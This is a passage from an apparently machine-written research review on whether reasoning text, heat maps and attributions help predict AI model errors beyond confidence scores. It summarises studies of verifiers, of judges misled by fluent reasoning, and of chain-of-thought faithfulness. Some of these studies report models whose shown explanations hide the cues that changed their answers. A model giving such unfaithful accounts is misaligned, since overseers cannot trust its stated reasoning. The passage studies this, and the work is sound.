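| Verifier's score | 0.751 | 0.649 | 0.102 |
| Verifier's score and confidence | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0 |

The difference in the bottom row is the information the text adds. In the top row, the text appears to add 0.102 bits, but all of that repeats the confidence score. Comparing the bottom-right cell with confidence alone, which has a loss of 0.720 bits, would also mislead, because that gain of 0.071 bits comes from knowledge the verifier had without the text.

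Real verifiers can get worse when they read the text, which makes the bottom-row difference negative. More text can't reduce the information available, so a stricter version of the fourth cell gives the error predictor both of the verifier's scores, with and without the text. The result also depends on the verifier, since one with unlimited knowledge and computing power would gain nothing from the text. None of the studies below fills all four cells.

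### Trained verifiers

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to score sampled solutions to school mathematics problems, then used the highest-scoring one. Later work split such verifiers into two types. An outcome reward model learns from labels for only the final answer, while a process reward model learns from a label for every step. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) cites Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) for this distinction.

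Step labels can come from people, as in Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K dataset, or from the model itself. In the second case, the model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. If 2 of 10 succeed, the step gets 0.2. One simple way to score a whole solution is to take its lowest step score.

An outcome verifier normally reads the whole solution, not only the answer, despite its name. The outcome verifier in *Landscape of Thoughts* (2025) assesses an entire reasoning path. The judge in *ReSI-Math* (2026) receives the problem and a full candidate solution, then outputs 1 or 0. During training, it receives a reward if its output matches a hidden label for the final answer.

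Comparing the two types therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, says that Lightman and colleagues showed step-level supervision can improve reasoning performance. That result is about the training signal. Suppose a solution reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out. An outcome label marks the solution as right, while step labels mark the mistakes, so verifiers trained on these labels learn different things from the same text. To measure what the text adds, a researcher would train two verifiers on outcome labels, one with the text and one without it.

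*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) comes closer, because it changes the input and keeps the trained verifier fixed. The researchers removed the question, the first half of the steps, the second half, or all the steps, which left only the final answer box. Errors were highest with only the answer box, particularly on two sets of harder mathematics problems, while removing the question had little effect. But a verifier that learned from full solutions may do badly on a bare answer just because it has never seen one. A verifier also can't check an answer against a question it doesn't have, so the small effect of removing the question suggests that it may be scoring how consistent the steps are with each other. The test includes no confidence score from the model that wrote the solutions.

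### Explanations that disagree with the passage

When the answer should come from a passage, a verifier can check the explanation against it. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) tested this on InstructGPT, an early commercial language model. The prompts contained a few worked examples with short explanations, so the model wrote a similar explanation for each new question. In one case, the passage said that one manga series had 24 volumes and another had 64. The model wrote that the first series had 64 and answered "64".

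They judged by hand whether each explanation agreed with the passage. The counts below follow from their percentages for 250 questions from an adversarial version of HotpotQA, with the explanation written before the answer:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation agrees with the passage | 152 | 47 |
| Explanation disagrees with the passage | 3 | 48 |

Disagreement was rare, but when it occurred, the answer was nearly always wrong. By these counts, the judgement provides about 0.26 bits of information about errors, before accounting for confidence. However, a person who has just compared the explanation with the passage can easily check the answer too. The table has no column for people who compared only the answer with the passage, and they might have caught most of the same errors.

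Ye and Durrett then replaced the human judgement with word overlap. For each sentence of the explanation, a program finds the paragraph that contains the largest share of the sentence's words. The explanation's score is the lowest of these shares. If one sentence has 90% of its words in its best-matching paragraph and the other has 60%, the score is 0.6. A linear model combines this score with the probability of the answer.

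This comparison does condition on confidence. The measure is the area under the coverage–accuracy curve, where random ranking would give about 58 and a perfect ranking about 90:

| The error predictor receives | 32 labelled examples | 64 labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (no training needed) | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Probability and features from another language model, RoBERTa | 65.6 | 66.1 |
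| Probability and word overlap | 66.0 | 68.8 |

Overlap closed about a sixth of the gap between the probability alone and a perfect ranking. Overlap's lead over the RoBERTa features is uncertain because the standard deviation across five sets of training examples was about 3 points. Explanations written after the answer couldn't have influenced it, but they also helped, raising the area under the curve from 58.4 to 62.6.

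On E-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, Ye and Durrett let the linear model change the predicted class and measured accuracy. The baseline used all the class probabilities:

| Labelled examples | 32 | 64 | 96 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 64.4% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Class probabilities and word overlap | 64.2% | 65.8% | 67.6% | 68.5% |

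The gain of 3.1 points with 128 examples goes beyond what the probabilities provide, but it may reflect information about the label rather than about errors. The linear model gives overlap a separate weight for each class. If explanations for "neither" tend to introduce words that the first sentence lacks, as in "the woman may not be his grandmother", low overlap points to that label. A control using the overlap between the two original sentences would show how much of this information is already in the input.

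A verifier can also check whether the explanation supports the answer that follows it. In 2022, this worked less well than checking agreement with the passage, because the model's explanations nearly always supported its answers. On the adversarial questions, 91.2% did, and the support check matched correctness 68.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the passage check.

Contradictions between reasoning and answer are more common when a user pushes a reasoning model to change its answer. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), a judge read the reasoning text without seeing the question or the right answer and reported which option it reached. In one test, Qwen3-32B changed its answer under pressure in 12.0% of cases with reasoning on. In 50.7% of those cases (interval 39% to 62%), the reasoning text still reached the right option. With reasoning off, the share was 12.8%.

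A program could flag such mismatches without any subject knowledge. How well the flag would detect errors also depends on how often right answers have mismatched reasoning and on whether the model's confidence has already fallen.

### A reader that sees only the reasoning

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, asked where a model's stated confidence comes from. They gave 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. When the model answered without reasoning, its stated confidence predicted whether its answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.56. When they made it reason for about 3,400 tokens first, the AUROC was 0.851.

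They then gave the reasoning text to a separate reader, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the answers considered in the text, predicted which one would be DeepSeek's final answer, and assigned a probability to each option. The entropy of those probabilities was the uncertainty score.

The reader reached an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as DeepSeek's stated confidence. Podolak and Verma conclude that nearly all of the confidence signal is in the text. But the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so each may well contain information that the other lacks. If both were normally distributed and a third of the answers were wrong, combining them would give an AUROC of roughly 0.89. Podolak and Verma don't combine them, so they don't measure how much the reader adds to confidence.

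Their prompts may also have helped the reader. The prompts included an instruction for DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, and the reasoning in one printed response includes "My confidence is high." A reader might recover less if the model discussed only the question.

A more serious problem is that the prompt for listing the options includes an instruction to add the correct answer, even if the text never mentions it. If DeepSeek considers a single answer, the list contains that answer and "Other / Unknown", plus the correct answer if DeepSeek's is wrong. The number of options then depends on whether DeepSeek made an error, and an extra option can only give the reader more ways to spread its probability. This could inflate the 0.841, though perhaps not by much if the reader gives unmentioned options almost no probability.

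### The same text under different instructions

A verifier's score also depends on what the researcher asks it to look for. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared six ways of getting a confidence rating for the answers of three open reasoning models. In three of them, the model rated its own answer as it gave it. In the other three, a judge read the finished reasoning text in a separate pass. These are the AUROCs:

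| Who rates the answer, and the instruction | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: rate confidence | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.700 |
| Model: check the reasoning | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.706 |
| Model: consider your own doubts | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.714 |
| Judge: rate confidence | 0.704 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| Judge: check the reasoning | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.715 |
| Judge: consider the solver's doubts | 0.676 | 0.720 | 0.680 |

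The three judges read the same text, yet their AUROCs in mathematics ranged from 0.676 to 0.738. Some of that spread could be chance, because a third of the mathematics average comes from a set of only 60 problems. But the judge that looked for doubts came last in all three subjects, behind the other two, which could consider whether the argument was sound. The doubt-seeking judge was told to rate how confident the solver seemed and not to solve the problem again, which makes it a more flexible version of a hedge count.

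The best judge was hardly better than the model's own rating, but Del and colleagues got a much larger improvement from a second sample. In their main experiment, stated confidence from one sample had an AUROC of 0.713 in mathematics, and averaging it with agreement over two samples gave 0.842. They didn't combine a judge's score with stated confidence or agreement, or test a judge that saw only the answer, so the judges occupy just the top-right cell of the design.

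### Fluent arguments for wrong answers

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, filled both cells of the top row. They showed ten language models the same answers with and without the reasoning text, and each replied only "certain" or "uncertain". One set consisted of 500 short factual questions from a collection called Natural Questions, of which Qwen3-8B had answered 23.2% correctly. The accuracy figures below are from the paper, and the other columns follow from its error rates. Each cell gives the result without the text, then with it:

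| Judge | Accuracy | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | AUROC of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58% → 33% | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% | 0.67 → 0.55 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 79% → 53% | 81% → 43% | 25% → 15% | 0.78 → 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 74% → 74% | 70% → 71% | 11% → 17% | 0.79 → 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63% → 76% | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% → 84% | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% | 0.81 → 0.74 |

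Qwen3-8B accepted most wrong answers when given the reasoning behind them. That reasoning is often fluent and sounds careful. In one of the paper's examples, a model is asked when Toyota first came to the United States, which was in 1957. Its reasoning cites a car sold in 1958, mentions that some sources might give 1957, and settles on 1958 as the commonly accepted answer. A judge with knowledge of the history could use this text to find the mistake, but without that knowledge, the text appears to show that the model considered 1957 and rejected it.

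Tu and colleagues conclude that weak judges are easily misled and that strong ones can partly use the reasoning as evidence. The second claim is less secure than the accuracy figures suggest. In the test set, 76.8% of the answers were wrong, and Claude's accuracy rose largely because it rejected more answers, both correct and incorrect. The AUROC of its verdicts fell. Seeing the reasoning lowered AUROC for nine of the ten judges and raised it only for DeepSeek-V3.1. However, yes-or-no verdicts measure a judge at a single threshold, so graded scores might have shown that Claude ranked the answers better with the reasoning than without it.

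The opposite distortion appears on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems of which Qwen3-8B solved 94%. When the model judged its own answers, seeing the reasoning text raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%. But it then accepted 99% of the answers and caught only 4 of the 30 errors, compared with 18 without the reasoning text.

Accuracy is easier to interpret on Tu and colleagues' balanced set of MATH-500 answers, 70 right and 70 wrong. Seeing the reasoning lowered accuracy for five of six judges, for example from 95.7% to 90.0% for GPT-4o and from 67.9% to 57.9% for Qwen3-8B. The sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from 52.9% to 63.6%.

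Reasoning from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, misled every judge. On the Natural Questions items, seeing the reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 88.0% to 51.6% and Claude's from 90.0% to 55.8%. GPT-4o accepted 17% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it.

The effect isn't always this large. In a separate test on the same collection, Qwen3-8B answered 36.6% of the questions correctly. It judged its own answers with 63.4% accuracy without the text and 63.3% with it. Qwen3-32B, judging the same answers, improved from 54.9% without the text to 62.3% with it. The size of the harm to weak judges therefore seems to depend a good deal on the questions or the details of the set-up.

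Tu and colleagues also edited the reasoning while leaving the answers alone, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the reasoning. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit. Placing these at the start of the text cut the share of answers that Qwen3-8B accepted from 91.0% to 61.0%, and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%. Placing them at the end cut the shares only to 86.0% and 39.2%. Making the statements false usually lowered acceptance further, but GPT-4o accepted slightly more answers when all the statements were false than when all were true. The judges evidently responded to how smoothly the text read as well as to whether it supported the answer.

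The bottom row is empty because the study never combines a verdict with the answering model's confidence. Results there could differ considerably from those in the top row. If a model writes its smoothest arguments when it is most confident, a judge that accepts smooth arguments mostly repeats the confidence score, and its verdict no longer reflects what it knew independently. Giving the error predictor the confidence score and both verdicts would preserve that knowledge. It would also show whether the two verdicts together help predict errors, for example if answers that a judge rejects when it sees only the answer but accepts with the reasoning are wrong unusually often.

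The judges also had to reply immediately, without reasoning first. For a mathematics problem, the text therefore supplies working that the judge had no chance to do. A judge with time to solve the problem could compare its own result with the answer, so it might benefit less from the text but might also be harder to mislead.

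## Predicting errors and being faithful are different properties

Reasoning that misleads a judge about an answer may still be an accurate record of how the model reached it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the prediction. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions (2024)* notes that faithfulness has no universally accepted formal definition and differs from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people.

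Tests of faithfulness compare an explanation with the model, so they don't need the correct answer, but tests of error prediction do. A heat map that highlights the shoulder in an X-ray is faithful if the network used the shoulder to make its prediction, whether or not such predictions are often wrong.

### Tests of faithfulness

The usual test for attributions changes the inputs marked as important and measures how much the output changes, as *What Makes a Good Explanation? (2022)* describes. Suppose a classifier calls a film review positive with a confidence of 0.9, and an attribution highlights three words. If removing those words lowers confidence to 0.5, the explanation is fairly comprehensive. If keeping only those words leaves confidence at 0.85, it is also nearly sufficient.

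But a review with missing words is unlike ordinary text, and that alone may change the model's output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models (2026)* therefore counts an attribution as faithful only if the model's training covered such inputs.

To test whether reasoning text is faithful, researchers often plant a cue, such as a hint, that changes the model's answer, then check whether the text mentions it. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarises the early result by Turpin and colleagues (2023), that hints and the position of the options shifted models' answers but the reasoning didn't mention them. Yüksel and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on twelve reasoning models. The models' internal reasoning acknowledged the cue 87.5% of the time, while the explanations shown to users did so only 28.6% of the time.

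A planted cue can also seem to cause changes that would have happened anyway. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) gave a model hints at the right answer to problems it had got wrong, and kept the responses that switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. When the model tried these problems again without a hint, it solved 59% of them.

Other researchers edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models finished solutions to school mathematics problems with errors inserted in the first, middle or last third. When the solutions ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", errors in the last third reduced the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model by 76 percentage points. Without that line, they reduced it by only 4 points. With the answer line included, the test mostly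 measured whether the model copied that line.

Garcia also added a wrong final line after correct reasoning. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63–100% of cases, but a 14-billion-parameter model did so in 30% and a 32-billion-parameter model in about 1%. These experiments show how models respond to a finished solution. When the models wrote their own solutions, they had settled on the answer early in fewer than 5% of cases.

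*A Positive Case for Faithfulness (2026)* tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question. It compares predictions made with and without the explanation, much like the nested comparison for errors, but the observer predicts the model's answer rather than whether that answer is right.

### Four combinations

An explanation can be faithful or not, and it can add information about errors or not:

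| | Adds information to the confidence score | Adds none |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A heat map that shows when a classifier relied on the background | An exact list of the points in a linear risk score |
| Unfaithful | Rambling text that accompanies errors but doesn't affect the answer | The same stock sentence for every prediction of pneumonia |

The background example is based on a network from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020). In its training images, every bird was in front of a sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. The network correctly classified 97% of pictures that showed only the background, and heat maps from all 15 methods tested put weight on the background. Suppose a similar network sometimes uses the animal and sometimes the background, and is given pictures of dogs in front of skies. If its predictions based on the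 background are wrong more often than others with the same confidence, a faithful heat map helps to find the errors.

In the linear example, a model gives one point each for fever, cough and fatigue, and the risk of error depends only on the total. One patient has a fever and a cough, and another has a fever and fatigue. Their explanations differ and both are exactly right, but the patients have the same total and therefore the same risk. The same can happen with a decision tree. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, point out that the path through a tree explains its prediction. If every path ends in a different confidence score, the score already identifies the path, so the explanation adds no information about errors.

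In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions, rambling text that accompanied the same predictions as the flag would add just as much information, whether or not it influenced any answer. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning (2026)* found a real signal that predicts errors without controlling them, though it came from a probe, not an explanation. The probe predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that used the words of the reasoning. Pushing the model's activations away from the error signal raised accuracy by at most 4%, and a stronger push made the smaller model worse.

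A stock sentence such as "The image shows typical signs of pneumonia" reveals only the predicted class, so it adds no information if the baseline already includes that class.

### Why faithfulness might help

The argument that faithful explanations should predict errors better rests on three premises, each only partly true: models make errors because they rely on bad reasons, a faithful explanation shows those reasons, and a reader can recognise them as bad.

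Models often reach the right answer for bad reasons. The bird network is right whenever birds appear in front of skies, and the newsgroup classifier was usually right when it relied on "Posting". A model can also have good reasons and still be wrong, for instance when an X-ray is ambiguous and even radiologists disagree about it.

An explanation can also be accurate but omit the reason that matters. Adebayo and colleagues trained a bird-and-dog classifier with 10% of the labels flipped. For each mislabelled training image, they compared its heat map with the one from a model trained on the correct label. The two maps were similar for every method, scoring 0.73 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. Both models probably relied on the animal, and a heat map can't show that one of them had learned the wrong label for it. The experiment tested for faults in training data, using images the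 models had already seen, so it doesn't show that heat maps fail to predict errors on new images.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline data. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, meet both conditions.

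In a linear model, a patient of exactly average age gets a SHAP value of zero for age, whether the predicted risk rises or falls with age. This happens only at the average. With a flexible model, the SHAP value can fail to show the direction for a patient of any age, because the model's predictions for very different patients can shift the average that SHAP uses for comparison.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any two ways a model could behave near an input, two models can behave in those different ways and still have the same attribution. In the worst case, using the attribution to tell the two behaviors apart is therefore no better than tossing a coin. The theorem requires a flexible class of models, such as neural networks, and it doesn't rule out success on most models. But in experiments with trained networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were also close to guessing when used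 to tell whether raising a feature would raise the output.

The theorem doesn't cover error prediction. It is about inferring which of many models produced an attribution for a fixed input, whereas an error predictor works with one model and many inputs. The predictor also learns from labelled outcomes whether a given SHAP value tends to accompany errors, so the value can be useful even if it misrepresents the model's behaviour near the input.

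There is weak evidence that more faithful methods predict errors better. On simple tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues found that LIME could describe a model's behaviour better than SHAP, and LIME also slightly outperformed SHAP in Ye and Durrett's error predictors. But this evidence covers only two methods, and the two studies used different models and data.

### Whether people recognise bad reasons

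Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog breed classifier. The testers saw images, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median rating for a normal model was 3 or 4, depending on the type of heat map. The median for a model that relied on backgrounds was 2 or 3. Most testers noticed that this model's heat maps didn't highlight the area they expected, but some still recommended it. Testers rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

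These testers rated whole models. Nguyen and colleagues, whose participants judged single predictions, included a heat map that couldn't be faithful. It came from a separate network that marks the most prominent object in a picture and has no access to the classifier. The table shows the share of right judgements:

| Shown with the image, label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
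| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heat map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent-object heat map | 72.1% | 61.7% |

Extremal perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that gives the predicted class the highest score, so its maps should do well on tests of sufficiency. But people who saw them did significantly worse on dog breeds than people who saw the prominent-object maps. On ImageNet, people's performance didn't differ significantly between the heat maps. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heat maps often highlight the main object whether the classifier is right or wrong.

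They also checked whether standard automatic scores for heat maps predict how much the maps help people. The correlation with people's accuracy was 0.15 to 0.22 for GradCAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 elsewhere. However, these scores measure overlap with boxes that people drew around the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The comparison also used only images that the classifier got right, so it tests whether people accept correct labels, not whether they catch errors.

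Reasoning text may be no easier to judge. Jeripity Venkata asked eight language models factual questions and showed them a document with a wrong answer. The same model sometimes followed the document under one set of instructions and rejected it under another. In 71 such cases, the two reasoning texts had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer both times and 0.140 for unrelated questions. For example, one document called Tsutomu Seki a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described him both times as an astronomer who had discovered a comet and taught guitar, but it partly accepted the document once and rejected it the other time.

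The comparison may exaggerate the similarity, because Jeripity Venkata first removed phrases such as "the document says", which could have shown a reader what decided the answer. On obscure topics, the models' confidence ratings correlated weakly (0.134) with whether the model had known the fact before it saw the document. But these ratings are confidence scores, so the correlation doesn't show that the argument itself helps.

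### Unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers

Unfaithfulness could be a warning sign in itself, even if nobody can spot a bad reason in the text. *FaithCoT-Bench (2025)* is a collection of reasoning texts from four language models, with human judgements of whether each text is faithful. Angdembay and colleagues analysed 1,303 of them:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
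| Judged faithful | 682 | 281 | 29% |
| Judged unfaithful | 107 | 233 | 69% |

By these counts, the judgement provides about 0.09 bits of information about errors, before accounting for confidence. The slightly different counts in the benchmark's paper give about 0.06 bits. Even a perfect detector of unfaithful text would miss more than half of the errors, because 281 of the 514 wrong answers had faithful reasoning.

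The human labels may overstate the link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators could probably see whether the answer was right, which may have affected their judgement of the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini gave a fairer test because it rated how unfaithful each text was without seeing the right answer. Its ratings predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.684, though this may partly reflect its own knowledge of which answers were wrong. The study didn't include the answering model's confidence.

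A common automatic test of faithfulness removes one step of the reasoning at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer changes, on the theory that the answer should depend on faithful reasoning. Against the human labels, its AUROC was 0.349, so it tended to rate unfaithful texts as more faithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can fill in a missing step, while an answer based on a made-up argument changes when part of the argument is removed.

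The same score may still help predict errors. It averaged about 0.38 for wrong answers and 0.27 for right ones, so wrong answers depended more on the written steps. But a model that can fill in missing steps is probably also confident, so the score may add little information beyond its confidence.

### Faithful words about confidence

Faithfulness can even guarantee that an explanation adds nothing. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, study whether the wording of reasoning text matches the model's internal confidence. For each step, a language model rates how decisive the wording is, D, from 0 to 1. With C as the internal confidence in that step, the faithfulness of the step is

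F = 1 − |D − C|

If the wording is perfectly faithful, D equals C at every step, so a reader who already has C learns nothing more from D. The wording could add information only by differing from C, for example if the model hedged on wrong answers that had high internal confidence. Faithful wording would still help users who can't see C.

In practice, neither the wording nor the internal confidence followed accuracy closely. The reasoning model QwQ-32B was right on 87% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems and 11% of a set of very hard expert questions, but the average decisiveness of its wording fell only from 0.75 to 0.55. Gani and colleagues estimated internal confidence in three ways, and the estimates averaged 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70 on the expert questions. The average faithfulness scores on those questions therefore depend on the estimate, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74, and show little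 about whether the answers are right. These are averages over whole datasets, so individual wrong answers may still have been worded less decisively.

### Measuring both on the same predictions

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured faithfulness, uncertainty and correctness on the same responses. They used a language model to identify which earlier steps were logically necessary for each reasoning step and for the final answer. They then measured how much the model's predictions relied on the earlier steps. Their unfaithfulness score for an answer is the share of this reliance that falls on steps the answer didn't need.

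These are the results for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The AUROCs follow from the effect sizes in the paper.

| Data | Rank correlation of unfaithfulness with the answer's entropy | AUROC of unfaithfulness for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.644 | 0.44 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 0.796 | 0.44 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (questions that need several facts) | 0.595 | 0.63 |

Less faithful answers were more uncertain in all the models and datasets, but they weren't consistently more likely to be wrong. A related measure, how much an answer relied on the steps it did need, predicted errors better, with AUROCs of 0.76, 0.63 and 0.71. Wrong answers relied on those steps more. On the two mathematics sets, this measure correlated only weakly with entropy (0.18 and 0.03), so it might add information about errors. But its link with errors was weaker in the other models, and Liu and colleagues report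 each association separately, without holding entropy fixed.

Adding these measures to a regression that already includes entropy would show whether faithfulness itself predicts errors, but not whether faithful explanations are more useful than unfaithful ones. No study seems to have measured both how faithful explanations are and how much they improve error prediction beyond confidence on the same predictions. A test could add a faithfulness score for each explanation to the nested comparison described earlier. For an attribution, this score could be the fall in confidence after deleting the highlighted words, minus the fall after deleting as many random words. Both error predictors would receive the score, so that the measured gain from the explanation features excludes what the score predicts by itself. Among predictions with similar confidence, the researcher would then compare this gain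 between the more faithful and the less faithful half of the explanations.

If the gain were 0.03 bits in the more faithful half and 0.01 bits in the other, about 2,200 test predictions would give an even chance of detecting the difference. The result could still be misleading, because explanations may be more faithful on some kinds of input than on others.

A second experiment would avoid this problem by using two copies of a classifier, trained from different random starting points. One error predictor would use the first copy's heat maps to predict that copy's errors. Another would predict the same errors from the second copy's maps for the same images and the same class. The second copy's maps should look just as sharp and plausible, but they describe a different network. Both predictors would need the class probabilities from both copies, since a disagreement between the copies is itself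 a sign of error. If both sets of maps predicted the first copy's errors equally well, the gain from heat maps wouldn't depend on how faithful they are to the first copy.

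## Whether the gain survives new data and changes decisions

Most of the gains described so far are evidence only that an explanation adds information about errors on the data used to fit the error predictor. They don't show whether it would still do so on other data or other models, or whether it would change what anyone does.

### Moving an error predictor to other questions

Ye and Durrett, who used LIME attributions to predict a question-answering model's errors, also trained error predictors on one dataset and tested them on another. The table gives areas under the coverage–F1 curve. Maximum probability needs no training, so a predictor that scores below it is worse than not training one.

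| Trained on | Tested on | Maximum probability | Probabilities and lengths | Input-only control | Control plus LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 77.9 |
| TriviaQA | SQuAD-Adversarial | 70.9 | 70.5 | 67.1 | 69.3 |
| HotpotQA | SQuAD-Adversarial | 70.9 | 70.6 | 69.1 | 68.8 |
| SQuAD-Adversarial | TriviaQA | 76.7 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
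| SQuAD-Adversarial | HotpotQA | 75.7 | 75.1 | 74.1 | 71.4 |

When trained on TriviaQA and tested on HotpotQA, or the reverse, the LIME predictor still outperformed maximum probability. It beat the control by 2.0 points on HotpotQA and 1.0 on TriviaQA, close to its leads when training and test questions came from the same collection (1.6 and 1.1). But the control was easy to beat here because its word features transferred badly. LIME's lead over the predictor that used only probabilities and lengths was 0.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.3 on HotpotQA, and the 0.3 could easily be chance.

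The gains did not transfer to or from the adversarial questions. LIME's gain had been largest on those questions, at 6.5 points over the control, but a LIME predictor trained on them did worse than the control on HotpotQA. It had presumably learned how attributions look when a passage contains a planted false answer, which does not help with ordinary passages. Ye and Durrett also found no sign of transfer between their two sentence-pair tasks.

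Fine-tuning the question-answering model was no more reliable. When the model was fine-tuned on HotpotQA and tested on TriviaQA, its maximum probability gave an area of 74.0, less than the original model's 76.7. When it was fine-tuned on TriviaQA and tested on HotpotQA, the area was 77.2, slightly better than LIME.

Attributions computed inside a language model also seem to signal errors differently from task to task. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) replaced some layers of Llama 3.1 8B with more interpretable substitutes and traced which internal features contributed to each step of the model's reasoning. They then trained a classifier on the shape of the resulting graph to find wrong steps. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.92 on synthetic arithmetic (best baseline 0.76) and 0.70 on school mathematics problems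 (best baseline 0.63), but the patterns that marked errors were highly domain-specific.

Those gains aren't strictly conditional on confidence either. The classifier's inputs include the model's output probability and entropy, but the main comparison has no baseline classifier of the same kind trained on those two numbers alone.

Error predictors may transfer more easily to harder problems of the same kind. *Playing Psychic* (2026) trained random forests on features of the reasoning text that two models wrote for coding tasks. Forests trained on the easiest of three difficulty levels generalised well to the other two, though the trends differed between benchmarks. Longer and more fragmented reasoning was associated with errors, and more varied vocabulary with correct answers. In Wang's study of visual puzzles, however, wrong attempts had slightly more varied vocabulary, so a feature that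 predicts correct answers on one task may predict errors on another.

Moran and Whiting also found little transfer with a classifier that used features of the text models wrote while judging their confidence. Its AUROC was 0.62 to 0.77 when it was trained and tested on the same benchmark, but at or near 0.5 in 17 of the 20 transfers to a different benchmark. The exceptions were the transfers in both directions between the two mathematics benchmarks and the transfer from SQuAD to LegalBench. Transfer from LegalBench to SQuAD gave only 0.51, so Moran and Whiting's description of these two as a cluster that keeps most of the signal holds in only one direction.

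### Signals, combinations and model families

Althoubi, who compared signals of correctness in eight language models, measured how much AUROC each signal lost between MATH-500 and four other benchmarks. A negative loss is an improvement:

| Signal | Average loss | Range over the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.140 | 0.079 to 0.220 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.104 | −0.007 to 0.167 |
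| Probe | 0.042 | −0.152 to 0.211 |
| Log-probability | −0.061 | −0.146 to 0.013 |

Althoubi calls length the least portable signal in the study. Length was less closely related to errors on the new questions, and overfitting can't explain the loss because ranking answers by length involves no fitted weights. The new answer format may matter more than the new questions, since half of the new benchmarks are multiple-choice. On AMC, a new benchmark of open-ended mathematics, length predicted one model's errors better than it predicted any model's errors on MATH-500.

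Agreement lost nearly as much as length in several models, so these figures don't show whether length adds less to agreement on new data. The six-signal combination is a more direct test. Its average gain over agreement was small (0.0118 AUROC) when the average included MATH-500, the data used to fit the combination, and disappeared on the new benchmarks (−0.0003).

On the new benchmarks, the combination beat agreement in three of the four models that reasoned before answering and did worse than agreement in all four that didn't. The first group gained about 0.014 on average and the second lost about the same amount, which is why the overall average is almost zero. Four models per group are too few to establish that the groups differ, but the combination may still give reasoning models a small gain. If it does, much of that gain may come from the probe, which isn't an explanation and had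 the second-largest weight in every model.

Althoubi also fitted the combination on one family of models and applied it to another, again testing on the new benchmarks:

| Fitted on | Applied to | Calibration error | Same, fitted on own family | AUROC | Same, fitted on own family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
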